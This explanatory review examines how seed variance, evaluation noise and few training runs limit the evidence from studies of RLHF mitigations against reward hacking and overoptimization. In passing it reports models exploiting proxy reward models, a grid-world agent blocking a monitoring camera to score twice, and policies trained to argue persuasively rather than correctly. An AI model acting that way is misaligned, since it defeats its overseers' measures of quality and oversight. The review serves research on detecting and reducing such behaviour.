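# Seed variance, statistical power and selective reporting in studies of RLHF mitigations

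## How an RLHF mitigation is tested and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognise a good response but cannot write a formula for one. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of responses, train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained against it for long enough often gets excellent scores for poor responses. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and they usually test one by training a model with it and another without it, on one or two tasks, and comparing the results.

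Training with the same recipe but a different random seed produces a different model, and the scores of two such models can differ by as much as the improvement a paper reports. To interpret a gain of two or three points, a reader therefore needs to know how much the score varies between seeds without the mitigation.

### The three stages of RLHF

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. This task, called TL;DR, has become a standard test for RLHF methods.

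The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model pretrained to predict the next word in a large body of text and train it further on human-written examples of the task (here, summaries).

Next they sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people mark which of the two they prefer. These choices are the training data for a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with one extra layer, the reward head, that outputs a single number *r* for each response. The usual training objective assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

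$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means a preference about 88 percent of the time.

In the last stage the language model, now the "policy", writes responses to a stream of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. PPO and GRPO are the two algorithms that matter here. Both compare each response with an expected score, which PPO estimates with an additional network and GRPO takes from the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. Developers also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point:

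$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and π the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model's training data came from models near the starting point, so its scores are less trustworthy further away.

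### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Human labels are expensive, which for years made it hard to measure how far a policy's score had diverged from its quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to those labels, trained policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

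The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed for a while and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with α and β depending on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller β means a later and higher peak, and β shrank as the proxy grew. *Overoptimization* is the name for this pattern, in which the proxy score rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward hacking* is the behaviour of earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps overoptimization for the measurable decline and treats it as one form of a broader problem.

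Gao and colleagues acknowledged that, because a gold model replaces human judgement with another network, the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. But the method is cheap and repeatable, and it is still in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) followed the same steps, using an open reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold scorer for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial language model, for the larger ones. It reported win rates, the share of prompts on which the gold scorer favoured the policy's response over a human-written one.

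A mitigation is any change to the reward model or the training method meant to reduce overoptimization or reward hacking, and most proposals belong to one of four families. Ensemble methods train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) did within Gao's design. A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting model, although in Gao's experiments it raised the gold score no more than stopping early would have. Reward shaping transforms the score before the policy trains on it, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly and then levels off. Penalties on flagged outputs, such as one of the methods in *IR³* (2026), subtract reward from responses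 with features that an earlier analysis linked to hacking.

### Where chance enters

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. A training run is one complete execution of a recipe with one seed. Chance enters a run in more places than one would guess from the phrase "three seeds".

Chance enters before RLHF begins. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. But when they were used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time, on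 both the summarisation and the dialogue task. Because pretraining is expensive, a study may start from a single published model. This holds the pretraining seed fixed, so the study's result strictly applies only to that model.

Reward modelling adds more randomness, because the new reward head starts from random weights and the preference pairs arrive in random order. The reward models within each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in these two ways. When developers train an adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of the whole model, the adapter's starting values are usually random too.

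Huang and colleagues then trained the policy on a million prompt-and-response episodes drawn from 116,722 posts, reshuffling the posts after each pass through them. The policy's responses were also sampled at random, because a language model picks each word by a weighted draw. I suspect nobody would worry much about this sampling in supervised fine-tuning, where the training text is the same whatever the seed.

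In reinforcement learning the policy trains on its own samples, so a lucky sample early on changes what it generates next, and therefore the data for every later step. Huang and colleagues saw this effect when they ran one recipe with four seeds. Two of their runs with the smallest model drifted far from the starting point and received a higher reward than the others, yet a GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. Some of those summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

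Rounding adds chance variation that no seed controls. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a+b)+c can differ slightly from a+(b+c), as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of preference training, five reruns with the same seed still did not give exactly the same results.

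Measurement introduces more chance after training. The test prompts are a finite, chosen set, the policy samples its answers to them, and the judge may be a language model whose verdicts vary. Eisenstein and colleagues showed their judge each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely word, does not remove all the variation. *Contextual Candour* (2026) still lists leftover variation in judge calls among the reasons its GRPO runs may differ.

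Papers that report several seeds do not always vary the same things. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the initial weights but never reached the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The paper correctly calls its reported spread a lower bound, though the full spread may be only modestly larger. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small models in each of three conditions and measured the standard deviation of their final losses (the typical distance of a result from the average). It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two sources were independent and simply added up, it would have been about 0.0105. Apparently almost any disturbance is enough to change the course of training,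 and further disturbances add little. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an extreme case, in which Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit of the initial weights and got a vastly different final model. These results come from pretraining and other kinds of network training, and may not carry over to RLHF, where sampled responses feed back into the data.

### Run-to-run variation and evaluation noise

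Chance affects both the model that training produces and the measurement of its score. Run-to-run variation is the spread of final scores when researchers repeat the same training recipe with different seeds. Evaluation noise is the uncertainty in one trained model's score that comes from a finite test set and sampled answers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured how much the seed alone changes a model's score, though in supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. They had spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes for a Greek-language model before they retrained one recipe, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. All three models answered the same 1,000 questions and always gave their most likely answer, so the gap can't come from different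 questions or from random sampling of answers. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any recipe effect they had been interpreting. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and one low run accounts for most of it here.

The standard error measures evaluation noise as the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited data would give. It shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the measured score, here from 42 to 58 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about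 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Two such models, tested separately, would need to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions and averaging several answers to each reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their test at ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.7 points, which is the figure to compare with the 4.4 points from training. An error bar based on the test set alone would have left out the larger source of variation. Conversely, as Wang points out, repeated runs on one fixed set of questions cannot show how the scores would change on a different set.

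A larger test set does not reduce run-to-run variation. Suppose a recipe produces models that answer 70 percent of questions correctly on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, and a researcher tests one of them on 1,000 questions. Evaluation noise adds a standard error of about 1.4 points. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add, and the reported score has a total uncertainty of √(3² + 1.4²), or 3.3 points. Testing the same model on 10,000 questions lowers the total only to 3.0 points. Averaging four training runs, each tested on its own 1,000 questions, lowers it to 1.7 points with fewer than half as many questions.

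The unit of replication, meaning what must be independently repeated to increase the sample size, therefore depends on the claim. Ten thousand prompts are a large sample for showing that one particular policy beats another. If the claim is that one training method beats another, the sample consists of training runs, so a study with one run per method has a sample of one for each method.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. A study with 30 percent power for a three-point gain will miss a true three-point gain seven times in ten, so finding no gain is weak evidence that the mitigation does nothing. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it would detect with that power.

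## What mitigation studies report and the case for few runs

Readers need to know how many times researchers trained each policy and what changed between repeats before they can judge whether a mitigation study could have detected the gain it reports. Papers differ a good deal in how much of this they state. The table below covers six papers that an editor suggested. Nobody searched the literature for others, so the table cannot show how common any practice is.

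In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model several reward heads and used the lowest of their scores, hoping to get the benefit of an ensemble without storing several full models. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied RLHF in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Their method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), corrects the policy's reward for the effect its responses will have on the next reward model.

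*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a four-by-four grid world and no language model. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to look only a few steps ahead while an overseer with longer foresight scores its actions. The agent then has no incentive to prepare a hack that is rewarded later. In this grid world, the hack is to block a monitoring camera and score twice.

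| Study | Policy runs per arm | Reward models | Tasks | Headline result | What the error bars cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues (2023) | Three PPO seeds in the main figure, one in most others | Five per ensemble | One (following instructions) | Wins 63.0% of comparisons with single reward models | PPO seeds in the main figure; the five opposing reward models for win rates |
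| Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) | One per KL penalty setting; no repeats reported | 25 per task and size | Three | 90.0% win rate, against 85.3% for a single reward model (best of 64 responses) | Accuracy of the reward models only |
| Ahmed and colleagues (2024) | Three seeds; stages repeated not stated | Three separate models, or one with three heads | One (following instructions) | Parity with a full ensemble, shown as curves | Not stated |
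| Fu and colleagues (2025) | No repeats reported | One for most methods | Two dialogue datasets | 70.8% win rate, against 67.0% for the runner-up | No error bars |
| Heath (2026) | Mostly one | Two small classifiers per learned overseer | One grid world | No hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour | No error bars |
| Gauthier and colleagues (2026) | Apparently one for the language model | One, retrained throughout | One (truthful answers) | 63.2% and 54.6% win rates for two versions | Test prompts |

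None of the six studies clearly reports retraining both the reward model and the policy for the mitigation arm. When the studies include error bars, these often measure something narrower than the claim.

Gauthier and colleagues report the most precise-looking numbers. A judge model compared an FPO policy with a standard one on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The FPO policy won 440 comparisons, lost 256 and tied 121. If the two policies were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in a trillion tries. But each question has only one verdict, which suggests one trained model per arm. The test shows that this FPO policy beats this standard policy, but not how often a retrained pair would give the same result.

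That version of FPO uses the model that supplies the true preferences. A second version, which chooses responses without that model, won 242 comparisons and lost 201. The reported p-value is 0.029, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the policies were equally good. It comes from a one-sided test, which counts only results in FPO's favour. The paper's checklist describes a two-sided test, which would give about 0.057, just above the customary threshold of 0.05.

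NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires the checklist. In one item, authors state whether they report error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Gauthier and colleagues answered yes, citing these p-values and the several seeds of a small simulation. Under the guidance, authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, but it need not be variation between training runs, so a test over prompts is acceptable.

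### The 2023 ensemble study

Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of using ensembles to reduce overoptimization in RLHF for language models. They rebuilt Gao's design from open models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, so in one version of the data they deliberately mislabelled 25 percent of the pairs.

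Each ensemble contained five reward models, and the researchers combined their scores in three ways. The first was a plain average. Worst-case optimization used the lowest of the five scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracted a charge for disagreement:

$$R = \bar{R} - w \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average of the *k* scores and *w* sets the size of the penalty. If one faulty reward model gives a response a high score and the other four give it low scores, the response loses much of its reward.

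The researchers first tested the ensembles with best-of-*n* sampling, which trains no policy. The model writes *n* responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With *n* as high as 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30 percent above the average single reward model's with clean labels and about 75 percent above it with noisy ones. Under PPO, the two conservative methods reduced overoptimization without a KL penalty and stopped it with a small penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop it, which considerably reduced the policy's performance.

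The main PPO figure shows the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. The researchers used a single seed for the other PPO comparisons of methods, "due to the low variance observed". But the three runs repeated only the policy's training and used the same reward models each time. Their low variance is evidence that PPO was stable in this set-up, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with a newly trained set of five reward models.

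The reward models may matter, because when the researchers optimized against each one separately with best-of-n sampling, some led to overoptimization and others did not. Accuracy on held-out data did not predict which ones would. An ensemble of five should vary less from one retraining to the next than a single reward model does, since reducing that variation is much of the purpose of an ensemble. The study doesn't show how much less, because it reports no second ensemble trained by the same recipe. The closest substitutes are the ensembles of other sizes or trained on other amounts of data. The conservative methods also did well with those, which is somewhat reassuring.

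Under PPO with noisy labels, uncertainty-weighted policies won 63.0 ± 3.1 percent of comparisons with policies trained on single reward models. The 3.1 is the standard deviation across the five single reward models used to train the opponents, so it measures variation among opponents. Retraining the ensemble could change the 63.0 by more or less than that. With the smallest reward models, the plain average won 50.8 percent and the uncertainty-weighted version 59.0 percent against the same five opponents, so the spread among those opponents does not measure how much of the 8-point gap is due to chance in training.

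For the main figure, the researchers chose each method's KL penalty by its best final gold score. They also report that score, which can make a method look better than it is. The harm is probably limited here because they show results at every penalty they tried with noisy labels, and the conservative ensembles matched or beat the average single reward model at all of them. The study is good evidence that conservative ensembles helped in this set-up, but much weaker evidence for the exact size of the gain or how the ensemble methods rank.

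### The cost of a run

One argument for using few runs is that each run takes a lot of computing time. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) describes an academic team's attempt to replicate an RLHF result from the year before. Each run used about eight A100 GPUs for three days. The team could do only one run at a time and generally waited several days for the GPUs. Comparing two methods with five seeds each would have taken at least 30 days of continuous computing, or 5,760 GPU-hours.

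Measurement can take just as much compute. Coste and colleagues report that generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 processor-hours. On a fixed compute budget, every repeat displaces another experiment, and requiring ten runs per arm would keep many university groups out of the field or limit them to very small models.

This is a fair reason for doing few runs, but it doesn't make their results any more certain. A researcher who can do only one run per arm can still make the claims that one run supports, the clearest being that something can happen. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries from another ensemble-trained policy doubled in length. All the reward models in an ensemble tended to score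 these features highly, so combining them did not help. One such policy is enough to refute the claim that ensembles always prevent reward hacking, whatever further seeds show. But one run gives very little evidence about how often the hacking happens.

The strength of the argument for few runs also depends on which stage of training needs a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues cite as an advantage of ensembles that fine-tuning extra reward models takes relatively little compute. They could therefore have trained a fresh ensemble for each of their three PPO seeds. This would have added ten reward models of 44 million parameters each to an experiment whose policy has 1.4 billion, and the spread between the three ensemble runs would then have included chance variation from both reward-model training and PPO.

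Cost is a weak reason for running few seeds in very small experiments, and the researchers who run them don't necessarily give it. Gauthier and colleagues repeated their small neural-network simulation over several seeds, and they don't cite cost in their checklist answer to justify how they ran the language model. Heath's best run with a learned overseer took 1,536 PPO steps on a tiny grid. He lists the lack of repeated seeds as a limitation and says confidence intervals are essential before anyone treats the numbers as reliable estimates.

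### Effects too large to be noise

Some differences are so large that repeating them seems pointless. Fu and colleagues report one. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares a response's score *r* with the scores of *M* reference responses written by the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_m)}}$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the policy gains almost nothing by pushing an already high score higher. After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), a judge model compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates were adjusted for length because judges tend to favour long answers. The PAR policy had a win rate of 70.8 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the policy trained with plain PPO, whose answers had become gibberish about "enchanting architectural mosaics".

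The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. For a gap of 70.7 points to be only two standard deviations wide, the standard deviation between seeds would have to be 25 points, which would be unusually large.

The weak point in this reasoning is the word "ordinary", which implies that scores cluster around an average. RLHF runs can instead split into those that collapse and those that don't, as Huang and colleagues' four runs with their smallest model did. If two equally good methods each collapse on half of their seeds, a study with one run of each has a one-in-four chance that the baseline collapses and the new method doesn't. The resulting gap would look very large but be entirely due to chance.

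Fu and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that PAR delayed collapse in their set-up. They did not formally repeat any single recipe, but several of their runs act as near-repeats. They trained PAR policies with several numbers of reference responses, from one to ten, and the training curves looked much alike. PAR also kept a high win rate on a second dataset and through a second epoch. Plain PPO and four of the seven competing methods collapsed.

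In the same table, PAR's lead over the runner-up is much smaller. The runner-up, which rescales rewards using the lowest and highest seen so far, won 67.0 percent, 3.8 points less than PAR. The lead is 4.4 points without the length adjustment, and at least 5 according to the abstract. For 3.8 points to equal two standard deviations of the difference between single runs, the run-to-run standard deviation could be no more than about 1.3 points. The 4.4 points of run-to-run variation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to PPO, but they make 1.3 seem too low to assume without evidence, and a lead this small could need many more than three repeats.

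The order also depends on when training stops. When Fu and colleagues used each method's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training) instead of its last, plain PPO won 70.5 percent and PAR 69.4, and all the methods fell between 68.9 and 72.3 percent. The researchers say that PAR does not improve peak performance and that its benefit is giving developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training. The large effect supports that claim about stability but not the ranking of the methods that stayed stable, though both appear in the same column of numbers.

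Claims that two methods perform equally well are even harder to support with few runs. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a reward model with three heads performs about as well as three separate reward models, based on three seeds per method on one dataset. With so few runs, similar-looking curves are weak evidence of equal performance. The researchers would need to show that the uncertainty around the difference excludes any gap large enough to matter. The comparison was also uneven, because they trained the members of the full ensemble for three epochs and the multi-head model for only one. Their claim about memory is better supported, because one model with three small heads takes up less space than three models regardless of the seed.

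### Agreement across tasks and models

A researcher with a budget for six training runs can repeat one experiment six times or run it once in each of six settings. The second plan has statistical merit. Each setting gets its own seed, so random variation in training tends to average out across settings, and the researcher also learns whether the effect holds when the task changes. If the claim is that a method helps across tasks of a certain kind, the sample consists of the tasks tested.

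Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against six kinds of ensemble, at three reward-model sizes, on summarisation and dialogue, then scored the policies with a larger reward model. At the weakest KL penalty with results for all three sizes, the ensembles beat the average single reward model in 35 of 36 comparisons.

These 36 results are far from independent, because within each combination of task and size, all six ensembles drew on the same pool of 25 reward models and were compared with the same baseline score. Counting one comparison per combination is safer, and ensembles came out ahead in all six. If ensembles made no difference, that would happen about once in 64 tries. Even these six comparisons are not fully independent, because the reward models for both tasks started from the same five pretrained copies at each size. Still, they are better evidence that ensembles help than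 six seeds on one task would have been.

The evidence is weaker for more specific questions. With the largest reward models on summarisation, the ensembles scored 0.4 to 0.7 points of reward higher than the single reward model at the weakest penalty. At a penalty thirty times stronger, only three of the six ensembles did better than the single model, and the gaps were below 0.1. Ensembles also gave only small improvements on the third task, which rewarded factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model on that task gave high scores to the same simple trick of writing very short summaries.

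Comparisons between kinds of ensemble also need care. On summarisation, averaging large reward models from different pretraining seeds gave a reward of 2.37 at the weakest penalty, and averaging ones that shared a pretraining seed gave 2.36. At the next penalty, the shared-seed ensemble led by 2.09 to 2.00. The researchers prefer to compare rewards at equal KL divergence, and find that ensembles with different pretraining seeds are consistently ahead on that basis. Agreement across settings supports that overall pattern, but a reader choosing an ensemble for a particular task has only one run per setting to go on.

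Agreement across settings is also weak evidence when every setting shares the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues' scoring model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was checking. When they used a separate language model as judge, they found more reward hacking. Repeating every run with the original scorer would have narrowed the error bars without correcting the overly favourable results.

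### Correct code before more seeds

The strongest practical argument for few runs is that the money is often better spent elsewhere, as in the replication described by ICLR Blogposts. The original paper, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, argued that RLHF can make language models better at convincing people that their answers are correct without making those answers correct more often. In one experiment, the policy read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

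The replication team ran the original code and got much the same result. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. This happened across multiple runs, so more seeds would have confirmed the finding.

The cause was in the code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o, a commercial language model, judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the reward model could only reward persuasive arguments.

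The team then gave both models the full story, which required a newer policy model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training (an appendix gives 36 to 70), and the reward hacking disappeared. More seeds could not have produced that correction, because every run would have used the same faulty code.

What removed the hacking is less clear. When the team put the shortened stories back but kept its other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but the hacking did not return. The missing text explains why the policy failed to learn, but the new model or the other changes must have played some part in ending the hacking. In its summary, the team attributes the hacking entirely to the missing information, which this test does not support. The team also retrained policies in only one of the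 original paper's settings and did not repeat that paper's study with human judges, so the broader claim about misleading people remains open.

For other studies in the table, too, a different experiment would have been more informative than another seed. Fu and colleagues tested both PPO and GRPO, and with GRPO they saw no reward hacking even without PAR, which they attribute to the absence of PPO's additional network. That comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt PAR than a more precise PPO result would be.

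Heath's learned overseers needed longer training above all. The best run showed no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for MONA with a perfect overseer. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments ran for about a million, so ten more short runs would mostly have repeated the same failure. He also did not retrain the agents behind his most dramatic contrast, 91.5 percent hacking under ordinary reinforcement learning and none under MONA. He took both figures from the original study's released data, which confirms the study's arithmetic but adds no new run.

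Fixing the set-up first is therefore sound advice when a flaw could plausibly have created the whole effect, but it doesn't protect against luck once the code is correct. In the replication's puzzling last result, for example, hacking did not return when the team reintroduced the shortened stories, and the team does not say how many seeds it ran. If the recipe produces hacking on only half of its seeds, a single run will show no hacking half of the time.

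## The case for many runs, drawn from deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning researchers encountered unrepeatable gains years before RLHF became common. They train neural networks by trial and error to play video games or control simulated robots, usually starting from random weights. Some tasks are small enough that a researcher can repeat a run a hundred times, and those who did found that many published comparisons rested on too few runs. PPO came to RLHF from this field and may have brought the variation between runs with it.

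### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.0016 in a t-test averaged over the whole of training. A reader who saw the two curves labelled as different algorithms would probably have concluded that one was better.

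Five runs was a normal sample at the time. Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs in seven earlier papers. Five of the papers used between three and nine, and the other two averaged only their best few runs.

The demonstration shows that five runs can mislead badly, but not how often they do. Only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five puts the best five against the worst five, so that split should be uncommon.

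Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between runs of the same algorithm. They first compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah as if they came from different algorithms. Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, gave a p-value of 0.031, even though both sets came from the same code for an algorithm called DDPG. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a significant difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more often than the intended 5 percent of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10 percent of the time.

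Those rates suggest that a proper statistical test gives reasonable protection against false differences even with five runs. But a paper that only compares averages has no such protection, because one of two identical methods will almost always have a higher average.

The greater problem with small samples is that they miss real effects. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that differ in how they add random exploration. Five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The apparent improvement was 39 percent, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They calculated that a study of this size had a 51 percent chance of missing a true difference that large, and that ten runs per version would reduce the chance to 19 percent. When they ran ten of each, the difference was significant. Their calculation assumes a one-sided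 test. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs per version for similar power.

Planning a study this way requires knowing the run-to-run standard deviation, which a small pilot estimates poorly. Colas and colleagues give the example of a five-run pilot that underestimates the standard deviation by 40 percent, an unlucky but plausible error. The researcher would then plan seven runs per arm when the study needs 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot alone. None of the six mitigation studies in the earlier table clearly reports more than three policy runs per arm for a language model.

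Repeating runs of one implementation also can't show how much the results depend on that implementation. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah with three public implementations, using the same network and nominally the same settings. The average final scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who used the weakest implementation as a baseline could report a large, repeatable improvement that came entirely from the baseline's code.

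### Published rankings after a hundred runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, checked whether published results on the Atari 100k benchmark would hold up if the experiments were repeated. The benchmark gives an algorithm the equivalent of two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most papers had used three or five runs per game and reported the median score across games, with each game's scores first rescaled so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

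The researchers trained each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew small sets from those 100 runs, 100,000 times, to see what a paper with so few runs might have reported. Several published medians were far above or below what the algorithm achieves on average. DER was probably better than OTR, although the published figures ranked them the other way round.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that reliable medians on this benchmark require 50 to 100 runs. When they compared an algorithm with an artificially improved copy of itself, they needed about 25 runs to establish a 25 percent improvement and about 100 to establish a 10 percent improvement. When they left the copy unimproved, the two medians could still differ by 20 percent with 100 runs each.

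Part of this uncertainty comes from the median, which depends almost entirely on the one or two games in the middle of the ranking. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all the scores, needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvement. Some of the misranking came from inconsistent scoring rules rather than chance. The published result for an algorithm called CURL used the best score reached during training, while others used the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far higher than CURL.

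"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also found that, on a set of six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, a number of claimed improvements were only "50-70% likely". That figure is the chance that one run of the new method beats one run of the old method on a randomly chosen game, so a method with a real but modest average gain could also score 60 percent.

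Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers to do however many runs are feasible and report how uncertain the result is. Five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the full Atari benchmark already take over 1,000 days of GPU time, and they call 50 to 100 runs infeasible for most projects. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm takes even more, hundreds to thousands of runs per algorithm and task. As an alternative to ranking algorithms, it recommends experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves.

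Three runs that agree are weak evidence that an algorithm works reliably. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and another algorithm 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. In about two-thirds of cases, the scores clearly departed from the normal distribution that many statistical tests assume. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, 30 percent of PPO runs failed while the rest learned. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 34 percent with three runs and 17 percent with five.

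*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared 3 seeds with 20 on eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. Coste and colleagues used a single PPO seed in most comparisons because three runs had shown this kind of agreement.

### A three-seed result repeated with thirty seeds

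*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) started from a typical small study, in which an agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in a seven-by-seven grid world, seeing only the area in front of it. In a pilot with three seeds, a network with memory beat a smaller one without memory by 17 to 42 percentage points. The environment, XLand-MiniGrid, is so small that Reveron-Fonseca could repeat the comparison with 30 seeds per network on a laptop in about six and a half hours.

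The network with memory succeeded on 84.0 percent of test maps, and the one without succeeded on 58.9 percent. The network with memory did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other, so the gap in the pilot was real.

Reveron-Fonseca then separated evaluation noise from differences produced by training. Replaying the same trained network on the same maps, with new random draws for its actions, shows the evaluation noise. Differences between networks that remain after averaging the replays come from training. Evaluation noise accounted for 25 percent of the variance in the gap between seeds, and real differences between trained networks accounted for nearly all the rest.

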